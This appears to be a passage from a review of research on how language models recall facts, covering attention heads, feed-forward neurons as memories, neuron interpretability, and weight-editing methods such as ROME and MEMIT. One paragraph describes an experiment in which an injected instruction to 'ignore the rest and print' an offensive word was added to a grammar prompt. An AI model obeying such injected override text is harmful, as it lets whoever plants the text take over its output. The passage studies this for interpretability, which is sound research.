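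The pattern was less clear in the larger Pythia 6.9B, where some relation heads promoted the correct sport for each athlete while attending only to the words "plays the sport of". When Chughtai and colleagues blocked those words from attending to the athlete's name, the heads promoted the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had therefore reached the relation's tokens first, an indirect route that attention knockout can miss.

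The three kinds of heads also appeared in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. But the prompts mostly concern sports, countries and other categories with a short list of common answers, where promoting the whole category helps most. Chughtai and colleagues describe the boundaries between the three kinds as somewhat arbitrary.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that favor either information in the prompt or memorized information. Each prompt stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. A model could answer with London, from the prompt, or Warsaw, from memory. The researchers paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave almost 63,000 prompts.

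Pythia-1.4b gave the memorized capital 43 percent of the time and the capital stated in the prompt 26 percent of the time. It gave the memorized capital more often when the country was common in its training text. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorized capital more often overall.

Yu and colleagues then computed how much each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads favored one city's score over the other's. They selected one "memory head" and one "in-context head" and multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant. When they multiplied the memory head's vectors by −0.7, the model gave the city in the prompt 86 percent of the time and the memorized city 4 percent. Because the multiplier is negative, it makes the head count against the memorized city instead of for it. The result therefore shows that the head can control the answer, but not that removing the head would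 stop the model from giving the memorized city.

The opposite change was harder to produce, as strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough if the feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge.

The memory head's weights mainly promote geographical words, and the head is not a general switch between memory and context. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' broader collection of facts, the model gave fewer memorized answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid answers.

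### Translating heads into words

All of these studies read heads through the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with whole states. *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a separate matrix for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each matrix turns its head's output into a score for every token and is trained to make those scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

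In one example, they asked the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red". For head 8 in layer 9, the lens gave mostly punctuation and common words. When they added an instruction to ignore the rest and print "Nazi", the lens gave "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". This seems to be the same head that Lv and colleagues found moving country names to the final token. A head that handles countries could plausibly produce those words.

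The examples are still weak evidence, because a lens could learn associations that the head doesn't contain. The 144 matrices have about 5.5 billion parameters in total, over thirty times as many as the model, and they are trained to predict the model's output from any useful information in a head's output. Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet tested the lenses quantitatively, and they suspected that a different training goal would suit attention better. A year later, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) still reported trained lenses only for GPT-2 small.

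### Supplying a missing name

In a related project, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, tried to repair failures on two-step questions. GPT-2 small has trouble with "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", though it can complete the sentence when the prompt names the Great Barrier Reef. They suspected that the attention heads fail to retrieve the reef's name, so they added it to the output of an attention layer:

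a(l) ← a(l) + τ · Σ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the output matrix's vector for the i-th token of the missing name, and τ sets the strength. In this example, the probability of "Australia" rose by 189 percent. For the prompt "The highest peak in the world is located in the", adding "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4 to 22.6 percent.

With the best layer and injection strength for each set of questions, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 45 percent in GPT-2 small and 68 percent in GPT-2 large on 106 handwritten questions. Injecting random common words on the same questions lowered that probability by about 4 to 10 percent on average, so the content of the injection matters. But Sakarvadia and colleagues did not compare the injected words with other words related to the answer. Injecting "reef" or "Queensland" might also have made "Australia" more likely.

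Their largest increase, 424 percent, came from GPT-2 small on 1,000 automatically generated questions. The model initially gave the right answer an average probability of 0.09 percent, so the answer remains very unlikely even after a fivefold increase. The model did no better when the prompt named the middle entity (0.07 percent), so a missing name can't have been the main problem on these questions.

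The handwritten questions fit the explanation better, since GPT-2 small gave the right answer an average probability of 15.7 percent with the name and 8.7 percent without it. The injections show that later layers can use a name that arrives through an attention layer's output, but not that a head would normally have supplied it. Biran and colleagues' results suggest that in larger models the name may instead become available too late for the second step.

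### Relations in the outputs of single heads

The studies by Geva et al. and Chughtai et al. imply that information about the relation reaches the final token partly through particular attention heads. In their 2026 study of relations, Popovič and Färber tested whether linear probes could recover it there. They used FewRel, a dataset of sentences labeled with the relation between two entities, such as "child" or "constellation".

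The researchers showed the model a sentence with both entities blanked out, asked for the complete version, and took the model's internal vectors just before the second entity. Because the blanked sentence came first, the model had already seen any clues to the relation that follow the second entity. For each test, the probe learned to distinguish five relations from five examples of each. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

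| Input to the probe | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's contribution separately | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| Full attention output | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| Each head's contribution from the first entity's last token | 65.0 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| The same contributions, summed over heads | 59.6 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 |

Most of the information that identifies the relation evidently doesn't come directly from the first entity's last token. The heads must collect much of it from other positions, presumably including the words that express the relation. This fits the knockout results, in which blocking those words also hurt performance.

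The remaining 60 to 65 percent is still well above chance, but it doesn't show that a name contains the relation. The name of a star makes "constellation" a better guess than "child", so the entity's type alone would help the probe. Because the model had already processed the blanked sentence when it generated the first entity, the state at that entity could also contain information about the relation from the sentence.

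Separate contributions may work better than the full output because signals from different heads blur or cancel when the model adds them together. Another possible reason is that the probe used only the 3,000 most useful numbers for each relation, and these came from a much larger set when the heads were separate. Later layers receive only the sum, so the 91 percent describes what a researcher can learn by looking inside the attention layers and may overstate what the rest of the model can use.

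The average F1 fell to between 67 and 72 percent when the probes classified 16 relations with the entities in either order. In Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 99 percent for "constellation" but only 40 percent for "part of". Probes were less precise for relations with many possible objects and for those whose entities tend to be connected in several ways. They were more precise when a relation's example sentences used similar words, which could mean that the probes rely on telltale vocabulary. To check this, Popovič and Färber traced the probes' decisions back to individual tokens and found that only 5 to 8 percent of the errors closely followed such word cues. However, every test sentence expressed one of the listed relations, so the probes were never tested on unrelated entities.

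## Evidence from feed-forward layers and single neurons

Causal tracing and the experiments that zeroed whole layers both suggest that models rely heavily on feed-forward layers to recall facts about a named entity. These layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Each layer consists of thousands of neurons, and researchers can inspect the input and output weights of each neuron separately. They disagree about whether inspecting single neurons explains how a model recalls a fact.

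### A layer as a lookup table

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a table. They wrote the layer's output as a sum over neurons:

m = Σ f(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ

Here x is the state entering the layer, kᵢ is the vector of neuron i's input weights (its key), vᵢ is the vector of its output weights (its value), and f is the nonlinear function. Their model used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron whose dot product x · k is 3 therefore adds 3v to the state, and one whose dot product is −2 adds nothing. The text determines how much of v the neuron adds, but v is the same for every text. Attention heads also have "keys" and "values", but those are different vectors.

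Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested the idea that a neuron's key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value promotes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. They used a 16-layer decoder-only model by Baevski and Auli, with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They did not test BERT or GPT-2, though they expected the same account to hold for BERT.

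The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65 to 80 percent of the sentence beginnings fit at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning became more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to passages about television shows.

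However, only one person judged each neuron, and the study did not compare the neurons with random directions, so some of the patterns may be coincidences. A neuron's 25 strongest activations also reveal little about what it does the rest of the time.

The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva, Schuster and colleagues multiplied each value by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with states, and checked whether its top token was the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but they matched 3.5 percent of the time in the upper layers. Random guessing would succeed 0.0004 percent of the time, but values whose top token was always "the" would also easily beat that rate. The match was much better in some hand-picked cases. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of the 50 texts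 that activated the neuron most.

A single neuron rarely determined a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token for the layer's output was not the top token of any individual neuron.

### Concepts in the output weights

Two years later, the same research group added a random baseline in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). Annotators looked for shared concepts among the 30 tokens that each value vector promoted most. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 percent of the tokens belonged to some concept, compared with 22.7 percent for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 percent. For semantic concepts alone, they were 24.9 and 4 percent. One of GPT-2's vectors promoted "drinks", "coffee",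 "tea" and "soda".

A neuron with activation m multiplies the unnormalized probability of a word w by

exp(e_w · m·v)

where e_w is the word's vector in the output matrix. If the dot product is 0.7, the neuron doubles the word's score, and three such neurons together multiply it by about eight. Many weak contributions can therefore produce a confident answer, which fits Chughtai and colleagues' picture of recall as a sum.

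The vectors also affect the model's output. When Geva, Caciularu and colleagues increased the weight of ten value vectors in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half. But this changed the tone rather than a fact. Recalling where the Space Needle is requires a link between one particular name and one particular city, which is more specific than the category encoded by a vector that promotes words for drinks.

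### From athletes to sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to follow such links neuron by neuron. They prompted Pythia-2.8b with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

They traced the lookup of an athlete's sport to feed-forward layers 2 to 6. In a two-token name such as "Michael Jordan", the first two attention layers bring the embedding of "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward layers then turn the combined vector into a state from which a linear probe can read the sport. Removing feed-forward layer 1 and all later attention at the name lost little accuracy. On a filtered set of athletes, the five remaining feed-forward layers still gave the right sport 86 percent of the time.

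They then tried to explain how those five layers do it. Individual neurons might recognize a full name in a single step, responding much more to "Michael Jordan" than their separate responses to "Michael" and "Jordan" would predict. The neurons that contributed most directly to the probe did behave this way, but much of the effect was already present in their inputs, before the nonlinear function acted, so earlier neurons must have produced part of it.

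The accuracy of a probe for the sport rose steadily through layers 2 to 4. Nanda and colleagues therefore rejected the strict version of another hypothesis, in which the first layers give each name an arbitrary code, unrelated to the codes of other names, and later layers look up the sport for that code. Under that hypothesis, a probe should do no better than chance on the states in between. They suspected that a looser version was partly true but found that very hard to prove or disprove.

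The team thinks the difficulty may lie in the task. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so it has to memorize each pairing separately. Training only requires the pairings to be correct, and many arrangements of the weights would produce correct pairings without any meaningful intermediate steps. The team gave up after six or seven person-months. They believe this kind of recall may be impossible to break down further, though they are far from certain.

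The negative result is limited because the five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, too many to determine what each one does from data on 1,500 athletes. The neurons also process all other text, and the team points out that names and sports alone can't show what else they represent. A neuron whose activity looks arbitrary on a list of athletes might follow a clear pattern on more varied text, such as Wikipedia.

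### Word patterns or knowledge

Dai and colleagues had reported a handful of "knowledge neurons" in BERT for each fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". One BERT neuron in layer 10 had high scores for both "this" and "that", and another in layer 9 for both "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words, but such changes seldom altered which word BERT ranked first.

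If the search finds a neuron for the plural as readily as neurons for Ireland's capital, then finding a neuron doesn't show that it stores a fact. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but don't fit neat grammatical or factual categories.

They also propose two stricter tests of a model's knowledge. If an edit makes the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If the model has learned that a dentist treats toothaches, its output should also be correct when "toothaches" is replaced with "tooth pain". Rank-one editing, a method that changes a feed-forward layer's weights, failed both tests.

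The grammar result is a good argument against treating the search as a detector of facts. It is a weaker argument against the broader claim that feed-forward layers contain factual information, because the same lookup could serve both grammar and facts. The stricter tests also measure what happens after an edit. A model might have learned "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" as separate entries, so changing one would not change the other. People usually mean more than this by knowledge, but the weights would still link Ottawa to Canada.

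### Spread out is not the same as unreadable

We can't tell whether a person could understand the neurons behind an answer just from how many there are. Suppose 200 neurons each push a model slightly toward "basketball" when it reads about Michael Jordan. One might promote sports in general, another Chicago, and another the names of professional leagues, and a patient researcher could explain the answer from these parts. Or each neuron might also push toward basketball for a few dozen unrelated names and toward baseball for others, with the errors canceling only when the neurons' effects are added together. Describing individual neurons then wouldn't help explain the answer. In both cases, removing one neuron would do little damage.

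*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that facts are spread out but readable. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the vector a neuron adds, whereas much of the earlier work described a neuron by the texts that activate it. They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The neuron contributes "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Texts about the two have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. The description could also miss the pattern because the neuron contributes "John" only when its activation is negative. Neurons in Llama have two sets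 of input weights, whose results the model multiplies together. When the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Neurons' output vectors also steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, so interpreting neurons by their outputs has some practical value.

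This is evidence that distributed facts can be intelligible, but "related to the fact" is a loose standard. The John neuron, for example, helps produce two answers but contains neither fact. It is also near the end of the network, where it may only be helping to output a name that earlier layers have retrieved.

The results don't necessarily conflict with *Fact Finding*, which concerned the first fifth of the network. Barez and colleagues caution that readings from the Jacobian lens are noisy in early layers. The neurons that map "Michael Jordan" to basketball could be hard to interpret even if the later neurons that help produce the word "basketball" are easy to interpret. In Pythia, too, the sport was readable from the state after layer 6, even though the steps that put it there were hard to interpret.

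Some facts may also involve fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. They also found that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

### How many neurons matter at once

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the directions autoencoders learn, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that feed-forward neurons are nearly as easy to understand as autoencoder features.

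The company Goodfire has made the broadest case for returning to neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its feed-forward layers into experts and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

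AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behavior. The model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a rough topic such as "Colorado" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

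In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata considers another model, Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and roughly estimates that 90 percent of these sides have one main job. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had rated about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and a different standard may each explain part of the difference. He calls his claim a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits and acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

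The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model can therefore be sparser by percentage and still leave researchers with far more neurons to explain.

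The post also notes that Goodfire left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8 to 18 percent, though 12 percent is enough if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not checked whether this holds for Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on token identity.

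Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from the opposite view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describing each neuron's activation as contributing to several features of the computation, depending on context. This is partly compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result, since a neuron could serve different purposes in different texts but rarely serve two unrelated ones at once.

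The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for testing Goodfire's methods on gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Facts about obscure people would also be a useful test, because a description based on a neuron's usual texts could easily miss what the neuron does for a name that appears in only a few of them.

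## Editing facts in the weights

Changing a feed-forward layer's weights and checking whether the model then outputs a different fact is a more direct test of what the layer contributes than describing its neurons. Dai and colleagues edited a few neurons for each fact in BERT. Meng and colleagues edited a whole matrix in GPT-2 XL to test the account of recall they had drawn from causal tracing. If middle feed-forward layers add facts about a subject at the end of its name, changing what one such layer adds at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", should be enough to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

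### Rank-one model editing

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes only W_out, the matrix that turns a layer's neuron activations into the layer's output. They treat this matrix, written W below, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the list of activations of all the layer's neurons at one position, and its value is the whole output Wk. This differs from the key-value account of Geva, Schuster and colleagues, in which each neuron has its own key and value.

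To move the Space Needle to Paris, a researcher takes three steps.

1. She finds the key for the subject. She runs the model on the name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at the last subject token, so that the key depends little on what comes before the name.
2. She finds a value for the new object. Starting from the layer's normal output at that token, she adjusts the vector until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it still treats the subject as a tower.
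3. She computes a new matrix that maps the key k to the value v:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and gives exactly v. Of all the matrices that map k to v, W′ changes the layer's outputs for the sampled keys the least, measured by total squared error.

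For any other key q, the new output is

W′q = Wq + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq

The edit therefore adds the same vector, Λ, in an amount that depends on the key, so it is "rank-one". The edit can alter the output weights of every neuron in the layer, so a successful edit doesn't show that a single neuron holds the fact.

### How an edit leaks to similar subjects

Suppose the layer has two neurons, W and C are both the identity matrix, the subject's key is k = (1, 0) and the new value is v = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer returns (1, 0) for this key, so the output must change by (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

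This matrix maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key and still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4). Its cosine similarity with the edited key is 0.6, so it receives 60 percent of the change. If it is the key for another Seattle landmark, the edit also shifts that landmark's output toward Paris.

ROME uses C to limit such leaks, but it protects the outputs for common keys partly by letting those for rare keys change more. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The output for (0.6, 0.8) would then move by only 9 percent of the change. However, the output for (0, 1), which was unaffected before, would move in the opposite direction by 64 percent of the change.

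Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate subjects, but the same problem remains. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted side effects of edits mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations.

### The CounterFact test

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, an existing set of questions, where it did little better than ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Both methods installed almost every new answer and did little damage to the unrelated facts in the test. But zsRE could miss unintended changes because it draws those facts from a very wide range, and an edit is most likely to affect facts about similar subjects.

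They therefore built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements whose new objects start out improbable. It measures three things after each edit:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts.
- The neighborhood score covers similar subjects for which the old object is correct. It is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers that object.

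The table shows the results in percent for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Fine-tuning also changed the answer for many of the similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes mostly prevented this, but then the new fact often failed to appear when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both and lowered the neighborhood score by less than 3 points. The knowledge-neuron method that Dai and colleagues used on BERT barely worked.

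These scores compare only two possible answers, so an edit can count as a success even if the model's most likely answer is something else. The edited models' text is more informative. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. ROME had thus changed more than one sentence, though Meng and colleagues warn that edited models generate made-up but plausible details to go with the new fact. Fifteen volunteers compared the texts and found ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact but somewhat less fluent than those from limited fine-tuning.

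Meng and colleagues also varied which layer and token they edited. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and they carried over to reworded prompts best at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peak at layer 15. The researchers took this match as evidence for their account of how the middle layers store facts.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the changes over several feed-forward layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer's matrix as

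Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys for the new facts and those of M are their target values. Unlike ROME, this formula doesn't force each key to give its target exactly. It balances the new facts against the old keys summarized in C. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues report that MEMIT can make about 100 times as many edits as other methods while generalizing well and leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged. But the comparison may depend on the test, because *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that scoring CounterFact as multiple choice appears to favor MEMIT over other methods. It also found that large numbers of MEMIT edits harmed the model's other abilities less than edits by those methods did.

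### Does tracing show where to edit?

The agreement between causal tracing and editing at the middle layers is an agreement between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the outputs of five neighboring feed-forward layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers and measured success by

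rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new object. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go. If a model stores each fact where tracing points, an edit there should work better than one elsewhere.

A stronger tracing effect at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers researchers normally edit, but editing the normal layers still worked.

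These percentages overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the variance probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and neighborhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with fine-tuning instead of ROME, so a lack of failures is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

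They also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Tracing was most useful when they added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and fine-tuned the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing and layer together explained only about 3 percent more of the variance than layer alone.

These results undermine the common argument that a model must have stored a fact in a component if changing that component changes the fact. ROME can change a fact at layer 6 even when tracing points to layer 18. Because each layer adds its output to the same state, an edited layer can supply a vector that outweighs the other layers' contributions. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence about where GPT-J stored the original fact. The results also give little reason to use tracing to choose a layer for a particular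 edit.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find which states carry information about a fact when the model recalls it, and editing is used to find where a change would best alter the answer. Their results don't show that causal tracing is wrong. They still credit it with revealing the role of the last subject token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens, but add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be better evidence for that role too.

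The original account could explain some of Hase and colleagues' results, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, an edit should work in layers other than the one that happens to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. The conjecture does not cover their finding that ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, which are not in the middle.

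### What an edit does not carry over

Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. The best results came from a simple method that states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Models can evidently use a fact more fully when it is in the prompt than when it is edited into their weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalization, which requires combining an edited fact with the model's other knowledge, as the hardest kind of ripple effect.

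Biran and colleagues' work on two-step questions suggests one possible reason. To place the Space Needle in France, the model may have to retrieve Paris and then look up its country. If the edit supplies "Paris" in a middle layer, too few layers may remain to look up the country.

Edits can also fail when no second step is required. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change a reversed statement, such as one that begins with "Seattle's best-known landmark". MEMIT has the same limit, so its users must edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. Niu and colleagues also found that edits fail on reversed statements. This happens with ROME because it ties the new object to a key that appears at the end of "Space Needle", and a prompt that asks for the name doesn't contain that key.

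The causal mask creates a similar problem with negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then tested them on the same prompt with "not" added at the end. Because "not" comes after "Darrieux", the state at "Darrieux" is identical in both prompts. The edited layer therefore adds the same push toward "English" each time, and only later processing could cancel it.

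Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT and eight related methods, though not ROME, on Llama 3 8B. On CounterFact, the edited models gave the new object 96 to 98 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 67 to 77 percent of the time on negated ones, where it is wrong. When the edit itself was negated ("is not English"), the models still completed the positive prompt with "English" 76 to 86 percent of the time.

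Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse of all nine methods on all four of their datasets, but their figures are less uniform than that. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new object on only 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts, compared with 65 to 78 percent of ordinary ones. Language models can also handle negation poorly without any editing, so the fairest comparison would be with how often an unedited model outputs "French" after "is not".

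Their second test avoids negation by asking Qwen 2.5 7B whether the new fact is true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the model completed the statement with the new fact 93 percent of the time but called the statement true only 37 percent of the time, although "true" was always the correct answer. For most of these facts, then, the edit linked the name to a word without changing how the model judged the statement.

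### Repeated edits and more realistic tests

The leaks from single edits can add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited one fact after another in GPT-J using ROME and MEMIT, and the neighborhood score kept falling with both methods. ROME installed new facts reliably until the model abruptly lost much of its ability. MEMIT installed slightly fewer facts, but a single MEMIT edit was less likely to break the model.

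Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing as a way to correct mistakes in question answering. They built a set of 19,249 questions and edited models to correctly answer those they had previously got wrong. The usual tests of editing are lenient because they feed the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer while it produces the later ones, and ignore anything it writes beyond the length of that answer. In Yang and colleagues' more realistic test, the model writes its answer freely and another language model judges it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 2 7B on the usual test, on the realistic test, and on the realistic test after 1,000 successive edits.

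| Method | Usual test, single edits | Realistic test, single edits | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Under the realistic test, single edits averaged 38.5 percent across six methods, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. WISE and GRACE, which store new facts in added components, lower this average, so it understates how well ROME and MEMIT performed.

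Much of ROME's drop came from what the model wrote after the right answer. On Llama 3 8B without extra instructions, ROME scored 95.4 percent when Yang and colleagues cut the output at the length of the correct answer and 47.8 percent when they let the model finish. One edited model answered that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Such repetition makes the edit much less useful, but the new weights still linked the question to the right person. The stricter scoring therefore matters less for whether weights can hold a fact than for repairing a chatbot.

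The last column shows a more serious problem. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT also failed almost every unrelated question, so the edits had damaged far more than the targeted facts. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method that Yang and colleagues tested this way on Llama 3 reached 30 percent with 1,000 edits.

This collapse isn't inevitable. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, and added each finished batch to the knowledge that later edits had to preserve. The edited model still produced the new object on 98 percent of CounterFact prompts. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable because the questions and scoring differed, but protecting earlier edits probably explains part of the gap.

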